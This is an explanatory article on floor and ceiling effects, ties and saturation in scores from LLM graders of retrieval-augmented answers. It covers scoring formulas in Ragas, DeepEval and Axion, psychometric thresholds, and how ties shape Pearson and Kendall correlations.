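# Floor and ceiling effects in scores given by language-model graders

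## How language models grade answers, and what floor and ceiling effects are

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now grade much of the text that other language models write. A developer gives the grading model a question, an answer and some instructions, and the model returns a score. This model is called an LLM grader or, in many papers, an LLM judge. Its scores are usually bounded to a fixed range, here 0 to 1. A ceiling effect occurs when many answers score at the top of the range, so the scores don't reflect differences in quality among them. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the range.

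### One answer, three grades

Suppose a visitor uses a museum's website to ask when the museum opens on Sundays and what a ticket costs. The site's language model generates the answer that the museum opens at ten, last entry is at four, an adult ticket costs 12 euros, children under six enter free, and the ticket desk takes cards. The museum's information page confirms everything except that the desk takes cards, which it does not mention.

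A holistic score is one number for the whole answer. Subtracting the lowest possible score and dividing by the width of the scale converts it to a number from 0 to 1. A 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 becomes 0.9, and a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. The model assigns a probability to each score it could print, and some methods use these probabilities to compute a weighted average of the possible scores, called the expected score.

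For a verdict ratio, the grader splits the answer into separate claims and gives each one a verdict, in this case supported or unsupported. The evaluator then divides the number of favourable verdicts by the total. Four of the museum answer's five claims are supported, so it gets 0.8. The same calculation works with a checklist of criteria instead of claims.

The grader can also return a single pass or fail. The museum answer fails and gets 0 if the instructions require support for every statement, but passes and gets 1 if they require only the right opening time and price. This format has no scores between 0 and 1, so every answer is at one end of the scale by design. The formats also don't share a common unit, so a holistic score of 0.9 is not evidence of a better answer than a verdict ratio of 0.8.

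### What the graders look for

The museum's system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for it. Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, reviewed 63 papers on evaluating such systems. They divide a RAG system into indexing (organising the document collection), retrieval (picking documents for a question) and generation (writing the answer). Mistakes can enter at each stage, so evaluators grade several qualities separately.

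Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved text supports what the answer says. Relevance is whether the answer addresses the question or, for the retrieval stage, whether the retrieved text bears on it. Correctness is agreement with the facts, which in practice usually means agreement with a reference answer that a person has written or approved. Recall is the share of the needed information that the answer or the retrieved text contains. An answer can do well on one of these qualities and badly on another. If the museum's page still shows last year's price, an answer that repeats it is faithful but incorrect. An answer that gives the opening time but leaves out the price can be completely faithful and have a recall of one half.

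Scores for the same quality can also come in different formats. To measure the relevance of retrieved text, Brehme and colleagues describe methods in which the LLM classifies a document as relevant or not. Ragas, a widely used evaluation framework, computes the proportion of sentences in the provided text that are useful. A table headed "context relevance" may therefore hold averages of zeros and ones from one tool and averages of fractions from another, and the two sets of underlying scores will have quite different histograms.

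### Counting the extremes

The extreme-score share is the fraction of scores exactly equal to the lowest or highest possible value. If ten answers score 0, 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the share is 20% at the floor and 50% at the ceiling. The two ends need separate figures because a combined 70% could come from mostly excellent answers or mostly terrible ones.

The tie rate is the probability that two answers drawn at random receive the same score. Ten answers form 45 different pairs. The five answers that scored 1 form 10 tied pairs and the two that scored 0 form one more, so the tie rate is 11/45, or about 24%. If the same answer can be drawn twice, the rate is 32%, but in a test set of several hundred answers the two methods give nearly the same figure. The scores don't show which answer in a tied pair is better, though a person who read the five top answers might well prefer one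 of them.

If those five answers had scored 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the share at the ceiling would be zero and the tie rate would drop to 2 in 45. But the gaps would still be so small that a second run of the grader might reverse the order of the answers. Saturation is the broader term for the loss of usable range that occurs when scores crowd together at or near an end of the scale.

### The terms and the 15% convention

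The terms "floor effect" and "ceiling effect" come from psychometrics, the measurement of abilities, attitudes and states of health through tests and questionnaires. A test without hard enough items gives the same top mark to able people and to very able people. Test designers were already dealing with this problem in the 1930s, when Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. They extended its range at both ends and added two "superior adult" tests, according to *Measuring Intelligence*, a review of their book.

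In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, Šimkovic, Träuble and Hutson (2019) identify two features of a ceiling effect from its dictionary definitions. First, scores bunch near the limit, so the measure stops responding to changes in what it is supposed to measure. Second, the spread and shape of the scores change, which can distort the results of statistical tests run on them.

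The bunching of scores near the top of a scale can be described precisely using an essential maximum, a value that stays the same whatever one adds to it. The speed of light is an example, because combined speeds never exceed it. To add values on such a scale, one maps each value from the bounded range to an unbounded one, adds them there, and maps the result back. One suitable mapping is the logit, log(x/(1 − x)). Equal gains in quality then raise the score less and less as it approaches 1. An improvement of one unit on the logit scale raises a score of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a score of 0.95 only to 0.98.

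In the logit model, no combination of lesser values ever reaches the limit. Šimkovic and colleagues contrast it with the Tobit model, a standard statistical tool in which lesser values can add up to the maximum and anything past the limit counts as the limit. The same grader can produce a cluster of scores at exactly 1, which looks more like the Tobit case, alongside a cluster at 0.97, which looks more like the logit case.

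More than 15% of scores at either end of a scale is usually considered too many. The figure goes back to McHorney and Tarlov (1995), in *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice*. They examined five general health questionnaires to see whether a doctor could use them to follow one patient over time. For each scale, they looked up the percentage of people with the worst and the best possible score. A scale with nobody at the ends exceeded their standard, a scale with 1% to 15% met it, and a scale with more than 15% failed. They cite earlier work for their reliability threshold, a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.95, but give no reference or argument for the 15%.

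The questionnaires had large ceiling effects. On the Nottingham Health Profile, between 48% and 78% of people had the best possible score, depending on the scale. On the SF-36, probably the best known of the five, the figure ranged from 1% to 56% and averaged 23%. Floor effects were mostly small. McHorney and Tarlov attributed the imbalance to the surveys' representation of health as the absence of limitations. A faithfulness score similarly represents quality as the absence of unsupported claims, so an answer with no such claims gets a 1 even if it has other faults.

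They saw two consequences for patients. Someone who starts with a perfect score cannot show improvement, and someone with a moderate problem may appear healthy on a survey that covers only severe ones. Both problems apply to graded answers with little change. But the 15% threshold was meant for monitoring individuals, whose scores need room to change. A developer who compares the average scores of two systems over 500 questions may still find a clear difference when 40% of the answers are at the ceiling. For LLM graders, it is reasonable to look at the histogram when more than 15% of scores are at the floor or ceiling, but crossing that threshold doesn't show that the grader is unfit for use.

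Later work in psychometrics kept the concept but adjusted the threshold to suit what was being measured. *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007) lists floor and ceiling effects among nine properties to check, with criteria based on existing guidelines and consensus within one research group. *The Swedish RAND-36*, a study of a Swedish health questionnaire, applies a threshold of 15% to whole scales and 50% to single questions. The higher threshold makes sense for single questions because, with few possible replies, many people will give the lowest or highest one whatever their health. The 15% rule is uninformative for pass-or-fail grades because every grade is at one end of the scale.

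*Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items* applied the convention outside medicine, to course ratings by trainee science teachers in Indonesia. All 22 items about lectures, teaching materials and practical classes exceeded the convention's 15% threshold, with about half of the respondents choosing the maximum. The mean ratings of about 3.5 and standard deviations of about 0.5 fit a four-point scale on which nearly everybody chose 3 or 4.

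Counting only the lowest and highest possible scores can miss most of a floor or ceiling effect. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version*, a study of a questionnaire for patients on anti-clotting drugs, found that 10.3% of respondents had the maximum total of 75 points, well below the limit for a ceiling effect. But 43.1% scored so close to the maximum that any further improvement would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

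### Why a ceiling appears

A histogram with half its scores at 1 has at least three possible explanations. One is that the answers really are all good. If the museum's system receives only questions about opening hours, and the information page covers them, perfect scores are correct and a better grader would give the same ones.

The answers may also differ in a way that the grader misses. For example, one answer might give the last entry time as five o'clock when the time on the page is four, and the grader might still mark the claim as supported. The scoring rule would have counted this error if the grader had caught it.

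Answers that differ in completeness can also get the same score even when every verdict is right. Suppose one answer gives the opening time and the price, and another gives only the opening time. The retrieved page supports every claim in both, so both have a faithfulness of 1. A better grader would not separate them, because the ratio does not account for what an answer leaves out.

Psychologists have disagreed about this ambiguity with human raters. In 2008 Simone Schnall reported that people who had just seen words related to cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference between the groups. Schnall replied that so many participants in the replication had given the maximum rating that no difference could have appeared. Šimkovic and colleagues list the re-analyses that followed, including a Tobit model that showed no significant effect and a simulation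 that put the chance of detecting the original effect at 70% to 84% despite the ceiling. Most of this evidence favours the view that there was truly no difference. The maximum ratings alone could not have settled the question, and the researchers never agreed on how to measure the ceiling's effect.

The explanations are easier to tell apart with LLM graders because experiments are inexpensive. An evaluator can ask experts to rank the answers that scored 1. If the experts see no differences either, the answers are probably as good as the scores suggest. The evaluator can also plant errors in good answers and grade them again. If an answer still scores 1 with a planted factual error, that suggests the grader is missing differences in quality. The evaluator can check the formula without an experiment by working out which differences between answers can change the result.

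### Saturated metrics and saturated benchmarks

The word "saturation" is more often applied to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, define benchmark saturation as a reduced ability to tell the models of interest apart, often but not always near the top of the scale. Models can bunch at 90%, for instance, when faulty reference answers put the last few points out of reach. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore reject any fixed score as the mark of saturation. They report a 2026 analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. The rate was only modestly lower among newer benchmarks, at 42.9% for those less than two years old compared with 54.5% for those more than five years old.

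A benchmark saturates when its questions become too easy for the models being tested. This can happen even with multiple-choice questions scored by an answer key, without an LLM grader. A metric saturates when its scores cluster together even though the answers differ, which can happen on very hard questions. The two problems need different fixes, since harder questions won't help if the scoring formula ignores omissions, and a finer scale won't help if every model answers everything correctly. An evaluator can find out which problem is present by regrading the same answers with a different method. If human experts or a stricter rubric then separate the answers, the questions were hard enough and the problem was the metric.

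### Agreement with people, on answers and on systems

Evaluators usually judge a grader by the correlation between its scores and human ratings of the same answers, expressed as a coefficient between −1 and 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the answers. Kendall correlation is the share of answer pairs that the grader and the humans put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Tied pairs belong to neither group, and versions of the coefficient differ in how they treat them.

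Scores can be used to compare single answers or whole systems. A developer needs accurate scores for individual answers to catch bad ones before users see them or to find out where a system fails, but choosing between two versions of a system only requires their averages to be in the right order. If two versions answer 200 questions and both score 1 on 150 of them, the grader doesn't rank the versions on those 150 questions, but the other 50 may be enough to separate the averages. A grader can also rank the answers within each system well and still put the systems in the wrong order, for example if it adds a small bonus to every answer in one system's style.

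A group's average score can rise even when many of its members don't improve. McHorney and Tarlov cite a study of patients who had a procedure to reopen their coronary arteries. Physical functioning rose by 19.1 points on average, a statistically significant gain. After allowing for measurement error, 48% of patients improved, 45% stayed the same and 7% got worse.

Discriminative power is the usual measure of how well a metric distinguishes whole systems. It is the fraction of system pairs that the metric separates with statistical significance on a given test set. Calculating it requires significance tests, but a review cited by Ulurmak and Kurban found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

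## How scoring rules put answers at 0 and 1

A verdict ratio is 1 only when the grader approves every claim in an answer, and 0 only when it rejects every claim. How often either happens depends on the number of claims, the chance that each one passes, and whether claims in the same answer tend to pass or fail together.

### Independent claims

If an answer contains n claims and the grader approves each one independently with probability p, the probability of a perfect score is p^n and the probability of a zero is (1 − p)^n. The extreme-score share is the sum of these probabilities.

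When p = 0.9, an answer with a single claim scores either 0 or 1, so 100% of scores are at the floor or ceiling. With three claims, 72.9% of answers score 1 and 0.1% score 0, or 73% in total. With ten claims, the total is 35%, nearly all at the ceiling. The share at 1 falls below the 15% threshold conventionally used in psychometrics only when answers have at least 19 claims. A fairly good system with ten claims per answer will therefore have about a third of its scores at 1 even if the grader makes no mistakes.

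The share of answers scoring 0 or 1 is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 25% for answers with three claims and 0.2% for answers with ten. It grows as p moves toward 0 or 1, so improving a system that is already good pushes more of its answers to the ceiling.

Under the same formula, grader errors can greatly change the share of answers that score 1. Suppose the source supports 80% of claims and the grader wrongly approves half of the rest. The pass rate for claims rises from 80% to 90%, and the share of five-claim answers that score 1 rises from 33% to 59%.

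Short answers get the highest share of extreme scores. According to Brehme and colleagues, one common type of question in RAG test sets calls for a single word, a number, or a yes or no. If the reply contains only one claim, its score has to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of p. Short answers also raise a test set's share of extreme scores more than its average answer length suggests. If half the answers have one claim and half have nine, the average is five claims and the share is 69%, compared with 59% if every answer had five claims.

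### Claims that pass or fail together

Independence is a poor assumption for RAG systems because the claims in an answer usually come from the same few documents. All five claims about opening hours and tickets can be right if the retriever finds the museum's information page, but they may all be wrong if it finds a different museum's page.

The grader's mistakes can also be correlated. In *Ragas*, the paper that introduced the framework, Es, James and colleagues (2023) list all the statements from an answer in a single prompt and ask the model for a verdict on each. A model that misreads the context could then get several verdicts wrong at once.

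In the beta-binomial model, verdicts on claims in the same answer are correlated. The model draws a pass rate for each answer from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and each claim in the answer then passes or fails independently at that rate. The average pass rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation between the verdicts on two claims in the same answer is 1/(α + β + 1).

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average pass rate is still 0.9, but few answers are near the average. About 62% of answers have a pass rate above 0.99, and about 8% have one below 0.5. The correlation between verdicts is 0.5.

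Taking the claims one at a time gives the same result. The first claim passes with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.95 if the first passed, and the third with probability 0.967 if both passed. Multiplying these gives an 83% chance of a perfect score. The chance that a claim fails is 10% for the first, 55% for the second if the first failed, and 70% for the third if both failed, so all three fail in 4% of answers. In general, the probability of a perfect score is the product of (α + k)/(α + β + k) for k from 0 to n − 1. Replacing the α in the numerator with β gives the probability of a zero.

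| Claims per answer | Score of 1, independent | Score of 0, independent | Score of 1, linked | Score of 0, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.1% | 83% | 4% |
| 5 | 59% | under 0.1% | 79% | 2% |
| 10 | 35% | under 0.1% | 74% | 1% |
| 20 | 12% | under 0.1% | 69% | 1% |

The combined share for linked claims is about 87% at n = 3 and 75% at n = 10. Longer answers reduce this share much less than they do when claims are independent.

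The values 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrative, and verdicts in a real system may be less correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 (α = 8.1, β = 0.9), 48% of ten-claim answers score 1. An evaluator who has stored the individual verdicts can estimate the correlation by grouping answers by number of claims and comparing each group's share of perfect scores with p^n, the share expected if verdicts were independent.

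For any distribution of pass rates, not only the beta, variation between answers raises both the expected share scoring 0 and the expected share scoring 1 when there are two or more claims, compared with independent claims that have the same average pass rate. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because p^n and (1 − p)^n are both convex. For example, a gain in p raises p^n by more than an equal loss lowers it.

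The model doesn't show why pass rates vary, because shared documents, a mix of easy and hard questions, and a grader that misreads whole answers can all produce the same histogram. In the first two cases the extreme scores may be correct, since some answers are entirely right or entirely wrong.

Splitting an answer into smaller claims won't necessarily reduce the number of scores at 0 and 1. A grader could divide "the museum opens at ten on Sundays" into a claim that it opens on Sundays and a claim that the opening time is ten. That adds one to the number of claims, but the two will nearly always pass or fail together.

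### Yes-or-no verdicts in Ragas

Es and colleagues compute faithfulness as a verdict ratio. An LLM turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements, then gives a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for each one.

Ragas still uses this formula, according to *Faithfulness*, its current documentation for the metric. The latest version of the framework is 0.4.3, according to its Python package index entry, *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations*. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) also applies the same two steps, with a binary verdict on each statement.

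Each statement gets a yes-or-no verdict with no partial credit, so the score depends on how the grader divides the answer into statements. In an example from the Ragas documentation, the context says Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, and the answer says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. Ragas splits the answer into one statement about the place and one about the date. The place passes and the date fails, so the score is 0.5. If the grader had kept the sentence whole, it would have failed and the score would have been 0. An answer with the correct date scores 1 either way.

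The same problem affects questions with several parts. A reply that gives the museum's opening hours but not the ticket price answers only half the question. *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from the monitoring-software company Langfuse, recommends deciding explicitly how the grader should score such partial answers. Without a rule, a pass-or-fail grader may give some of them 1 and others 0.

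Running the grader several times doesn't necessarily produce a score between 0 and 1. Ragas' *Metrics* code (version 0.3.9) includes a function that combines repeated binary verdicts by majority vote. If the grader approves a claim in two runs out of three, the majority vote gives it a full pass, while an average would give 0.67. Custom category-based metrics in that version also default to the values "pass" and "fail".

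### Claims the source doesn't mention

DeepEval, an open-source testing framework from Confident AI, has a faithfulness metric with a nearly identical formula but a different test for each claim. According to its current documentation, *Faithfulness*, the metric divides the number of truthful claims by the total number of claims and counts a claim as truthful if it doesn't contradict any fact in the retrieved text. A claim that the text never mentions therefore passes.

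In the museum example, the information page confirms four of the answer's five claims but doesn't cover whether the ticket desk takes cards. Ragas gives this answer 0.8, while DeepEval with its default settings gives it 1. DeepEval's penalize_ambiguous_claims option, off by default, stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful. Its strict mode, also off by default, gives 1 to a perfect answer and 0 to any other. The results below assume that the grader labels the claim about cards as ambiguous.

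| Rule | Score of the museum answer |
|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.8 |
| DeepEval faithfulness, default settings | 1 |
| DeepEval, ambiguous claims penalised | 0.8 |
| DeepEval, strict mode | 1 |
| DeepEval, strict mode and ambiguous claims penalised | 0 |

The difference can be even larger when retrieval fails. Suppose the retriever returns only the museum's parking information. Nothing there contradicts the five claims, so the default score is 1. If the developer penalises ambiguous claims and the grader labels all five as ambiguous, the score is 0.

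The documentation's FAQ gives the opposite rule, that a true claim counts as unfaithful if the retrieved text doesn't include it. The default setting for ambiguous claims fits the contradiction rule better. A developer can check which rule applies by grading an answer whose only claim isn't mentioned in the retrieved text.

Another DeepEval setting limits how many facts the grader extracts from the retrieved text. There is no limit by default. With a low limit, a false claim may pass because the grader did not extract the fact that contradicts it, which would move more scores towards 1.

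The framework also changes quickly. *The LLM Evaluation Framework*, DeepEval's entry in the Python package index, lists version 4.3.6, and Ip (2026), in *deepeval 4.3.5*, lists 15 releases between 3 September and 24 November 2026. Anyone who publishes scores from such a tool should give its version and settings.

### Thresholds, strict modes and clipping

A pass threshold turns a fractional score into a pass or fail. DeepEval's default threshold for faithfulness is 0.5. The original score remains available, but a team that reports only the pass rate treats an answer with half its claims supported the same as a perfect one.

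The choice of threshold can greatly change how many answers get a 1. Suppose every answer has ten independent claims and p = 0.9, so the average verdict ratio is 0.90. More than 99.9% of answers pass at a threshold of 0.5, but only 35% get a 1 in strict mode. With linked claims (α = 0.9, β = 0.1), the average ratio is the same, but 74% get a 1 in strict mode. Two systems with the same proportion of supported claims can therefore have very different strict scores, depending on whether the unsupported claims are spread out or concentrated in a few answers. This sensitivity can be a good reason to use strict mode, for example if one false statement makes a medical answer unusable.

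Some tools also apply thresholds to single claims. In its hybrid mode, DeepEval sends each claim to Jev, a model that returns probabilities, and counts the claim as truthful if the probability of "yes" is above 0.65, contradictory if it is below 0.35, and borderline in between. The formula then treats a claim at 0.66 the same as one at 0.99. In another mode, Jev answers three questions about the whole answer, and the score is a weighted average of the three results, so it is exactly 1 only if all three are 1.

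Clipping also produces zeros. In the faithfulness metric of Axion, another evaluation tool, a contradicted claim counts −1. The tool averages the values of all claims and replaces any negative result with 0. If supported claims count 1, an answer with two supported and three contradicted claims averages −0.2 and scores 0, the same as an answer with five contradicted claims. The Tobit model describes data of this kind, in which every value below a limit is recorded as the limit.

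Scoring contradicted claims as −1 and clipping negative totals to 0 gives even a good system more zeros. If each answer has three independent claims, each claim has a 0.9 probability of being supported, and every unsupported claim contradicts the source, an ordinary verdict ratio puts 0.1% of answers at 0. With clipping, 2.8% of answers score 0, because those with one supported claim and two contradicted ones are included. Axion's strict mode also gives −1 to claims without evidence, so an answer can score 0 without contradicting the source.

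### Evasive answers

Ragas computes answer relevance from the similarity between questions, not as a ratio of verdicts. An LLM writes questions that the answer could be a reply to, three by default. An embedding model then converts these questions and the user's question into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The score is the average cosine similarity between the user's question and the generated ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1, and for questions like these it usually falls between 0 and 1.

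This formula should rarely give a score of exactly 1, because a generated question would normally have to match the original almost word for word. In the example from Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, a direct and correct answer about the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917.

An additional rule can produce scores of exactly 0. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* documents a reimplementation of the core logic of the Ragas metric. Each time the LLM writes a question, it also labels the answer as committal or noncommittal (for example, "I don't know"). If all three labels are noncommittal, the tool sets the score to 0, whatever the average similarity. Neither the 2023 paper nor the current Ragas documentation mentions this rule, so the evidence that Ragas uses it is second-hand. Evalite's *answer relevancy*, which documents another testing tool, describes the same rule.

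Under the rule, an answer with two noncommittal labels keeps its full average, perhaps 0.7, while one with three gets 0. A hedged answer near this boundary could move between the two scores from one run to the next.

A zero is reasonable for a reply that avoids a question the documents answer, but it is harder to defend when the documents don't contain the answer and "I don't know" is the best possible reply. A test set with many unanswerable questions will then have a cluster of scores at the floor that includes correct "I don't know" replies. If the grader extracts no claims from such a reply, the faithfulness ratio is 0/0, and the programmer has to choose whether to return 1, 0 or no score.

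DeepEval has a metric with almost the same name, answer relevancy, but computes it as the number of relevant statements divided by the total number of statements. A short answer that stays on topic therefore gets exactly 1. The same answers could have a large cluster at the ceiling in one framework and none in the other.

### Why holistic scores reach the top

No formula determines a holistic score, so explanations for scores at the top or bottom of the scale concern the grader's behaviour, the wording of the prompt, and how the tool converts the model's output into a number.

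One proposed cause is that the grader starts from full marks and subtracts points for the faults it finds. Some prompts ask for roughly this. As a baseline for their own method, Es and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate faithfulness from 0 to 10 and to penalise any claim it could not deduce from the context. The prompt lists nothing that earns points, so it gives no basis for a score below 10 when the model finds no fault.

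Graders may also do this when the prompt is neutral, but this is a conjecture. Leniency towards flawed answers would be consistent with it, but a grader that checks for faults and misses them would also appear lenient. A direct test would be to grade the same answers with one prompt that deducts points for faults and another that awards them for merits, then compare the share of answers that get the top score under each.

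Another possible cause is that graders tend to give a few round numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, a grader might use only a handful of the whole numbers. If it uses only multiples of ten, an answer that deserves 96 will probably get 100. If it gives 95 most often, good answers cluster just below the ceiling, which raises the tie rate without adding to the extreme-score share. A histogram of the raw scores shows whether a grader has this tendency, and experiments with finer scales can test how much it matters. The usual explanation, that models imitate the round grades in their training text, is a conjecture.

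Some scales have only a few possible scores. The Answer Accuracy metric in Ragas' *nvidia metrics* rates a response 0 if it is inaccurate, 2 if it partially agrees with the reference answer and 4 if it agrees exactly, so two of the three ratings are at the ends of the scale. The metric converts two ratings to the range from 0 to 1 and averages them, so the final score can take only five values.

The usual method reports only the most probable score, so it can put an answer at exactly 1 even when the grader gives lower scores some probability. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, the grader gives one answer a 60% chance of a 5, a 30% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. It gives a second answer a 99% chance of a 5 and a 1% chance of a 4. The most probable score is 5 for both, which becomes 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected scores, rescaled the same way, are 0.875 and 0.9975. Only an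 answer with a 100% chance of a 5 has an expected score of exactly 1. The usual method therefore discards a difference between the two answers, but whether that difference reflects their quality has to be tested empirically.

Experiments have confirmed that the wording of the prompt affects holistic scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. While grading a financial advice assistant, they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt, and the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

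They then tested five grading models on four datasets with a scale from 1 to 5. Without changing the answers being graded, they reordered the score descriptions, replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer labelled with a score of 5. Each change altered between 16% and 52% of the scores, depending on the model and dataset. With GPT-4o on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses, listing the descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of the scores. Adding the reference answer changed 46% of them, and the average change across all responses was 0.56 points, or 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

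The figure for the reference answer is hard to interpret because the original prompt had no reference answer, so some of the changes may be corrections by a grader with better information. The results for order and labels are clearer because changing them gives the grader no new information about the answer. But these percentages count changes in both directions, so they don't show that a particular prompt moves scores towards 5.

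Li and colleagues set the models' temperature to 0, so each model chose its most probable output. This may explain some of the changes. If a grader is almost evenly split between 4 and 5, a slight change in the prompt can move the probability of a 5 from 51% to 49%. The rescaled score then drops from 1 to 0.75, while the expected score drops by only 0.005.

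## What extreme scores do to ties, correlation and comparisons between systems

If a fraction a of answers score 0 and a fraction b score 1, two answers drawn at random both score 0 with probability a² and both score 1 with probability b². The tie rate is therefore at least a² + b², and any ties at scores between 0 and 1 add to it.

### How many answers tie

Suppose 80% of a grader's scores are at the ends of the scale. If 40% are at each end, at least 0.16 + 0.16 = 32% of pairs tie. If all 80% are at the top, at least 64% of pairs tie. Ties among the other 20% of answers add at most four percentage points, which happens if those answers all get the same score. So with the same share of extreme scores, the two answers in a pair get different scores about two thirds of the time in the first case and about a third of the time in the second.

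The bound can also be far below the actual tie rate. If each answer has ten independent claims and each claim passes with probability 0.9, 35% of answers score 1 and almost none score 0, so the bound is 12%. The actual tie rate is 31%, because another 39% of answers have exactly one rejected claim and tie at 0.9.

Two answers to the same question tie more often than two answers drawn from the whole test set. Suppose every answer to the easy half of the set scores 1, along with 60% of the answers to the hard half. Then 80% of all answers score 1, so two answers drawn from the whole set both score 1 in 64% of cases. Two answers to the same question both score 1 in 68% of cases, the average of 100% for easy questions and 36% for hard ones.

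Some developers generate several answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. If each of four candidates independently has an 80% chance of getting the maximum score of 1, two or more of them tie at that score 97% of the time. The choice among those candidates is then arbitrary unless the developer has a second criterion.

### Pearson correlation after coarse scoring

Coarse scoring lowers the correlation with human ratings even if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution and the grader passes every answer above a cutoff. Let p be the share of answers that pass, z the distance of the cutoff from the mean in standard deviations, and φ(z) the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The Pearson correlation between quality and the pass-or-fail score is then

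φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)).

The numerator is the covariance between quality and the score, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the score. If human ratings are a linear function of quality plus unrelated error, their correlation with the grader's scores shrinks by the same factor.

| Share of answers that pass | Factor | A correlation of 0.70 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
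| 98% | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The factors for 10% and 2% are the same as those for 90% and 98%. A pass-or-fail grader whose scores correlate with people's at 0.56 on a hard test set and 0.41 on an easy one may therefore be equally accurate on both.

A grader that reports exact scores below the ceiling doesn't always do better on this measure than one that reports only pass or fail. If half of the answers share the top score and the rest keep their exact quality scores, the factor is 0.86, compared with 0.80 for pass or fail. But if 80% share the top score, the factor is 0.65, compared with 0.70 for pass or fail at the same cutoff. The Pearson coefficient is lower in this case, even though the exact scores contain more information, because the few answers below the ceiling have widely spread scores, which strongly affect how well a straight line fits.

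### Kendall's tau-a and tau-b

The versions of Kendall's coefficient differ in what they divide by. Tau-a takes the number of pairs that the grader and the humans put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Tied pairs still count in that total, so tau-a can't reach 1 when there are ties, even if the grader reproduces the human scores exactly.

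Tau-b has the same numerator but a smaller denominator, √(G × H), where G is the number of pairs in which the grader gives the two items different scores and H is the number in which the humans do.

If the humans have no ties, H is the number of all pairs, and G is that number multiplied by (1 − tie rate). The numerator can't be larger than G, so tau-a is at most 1 − tie rate and tau-b is at most √(1 − tie rate). A tie rate of 32% limits tau-a to 0.68 and tau-b to 0.82, and a tie rate of 64% limits them to 0.36 and 0.60. A grader reaches these limits only if it orders every untied pair correctly.

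In the earlier example, five of the ten answers score 1 and two score 0, so 11 of the 45 pairs tie. If people rank all ten answers without ties and agree with the grader on the other 34 pairs, tau-a is 34/45 = 0.76 and tau-b is 0.87. If people instead tie the same 11 pairs, tau-b is 1 and tau-a is still 0.76.

### When people also give ties

Human ratings often contain many ties, some of them between answers that have no faults. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag studied this in machine translation in *Ties Matter* (2023), using expert translators' ratings for three language pairs. The experts gave the same score to 42% to 53% of pairs of translations of the same text. Most of these ties were between two translations with no errors. GEMBA, which prompts GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a quality score, tied 47% to 70% of pairs. Two metrics trained to predict a continuous score almost never gave ties.

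Tau-b gives no direct credit for predicting a human tie. Deutsch and colleagues show this with six items that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it ranks the six pairs that people tied. Tau-b is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second.

They instead propose pairwise accuracy, which is the share of all pairs that the metric orders or ties correctly. By this measure, the two metrics score 0.93 and 0.60.

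The choice of coefficient can greatly change a grader's rank. On English-to-German translation, GEMBA with GPT-4 ranked first of 18 metrics under tau-b, sixth under pairwise accuracy, and fifteenth under an older variant of tau that treats every tie in the metric's scores as a wrong order. Under the older variant, breaking the ties at random would have raised the GPT-3.5 version's coefficient from −0.34 to about 0.15, although random choices add no information about quality.

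Pairwise accuracy needs a baseline, however. A metric that gives every translation the same score reached 53.4% on the same data, because people had rated that share of the pairs as ties. GEMBA reached 54.5% with GPT-3.5 and 57.3% with GPT-4, and the best metric reached 60.5%. When people consider half of the pairs equal, a grader that gives nearly every translation the top score can still have a respectable accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for the pairs people tied and the pairs they didn't makes this problem visible.

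Ties cause another problem when evaluators compute a correlation for each question and then average the results. If a grader gives every answer to a question a 1, the correlation for that question is undefined, and evaluators commonly leave the question out. MaTESe, a metric that predicts individual translation errors, had an average tau-b of 0.281 over the 773 texts where it was defined. Metric-X, which gives continuous scores, had a lower average of 0.270 over 1,133 texts, but a higher one of 0.296 on the same 773 texts. Deutsch and colleagues also rounded Metric-X's scores into a few wide bands, and its average correlation rose sharply as the difficult texts dropped out. An evaluator who reports average correlations for a saturated grader should also report how many questions the average includes.

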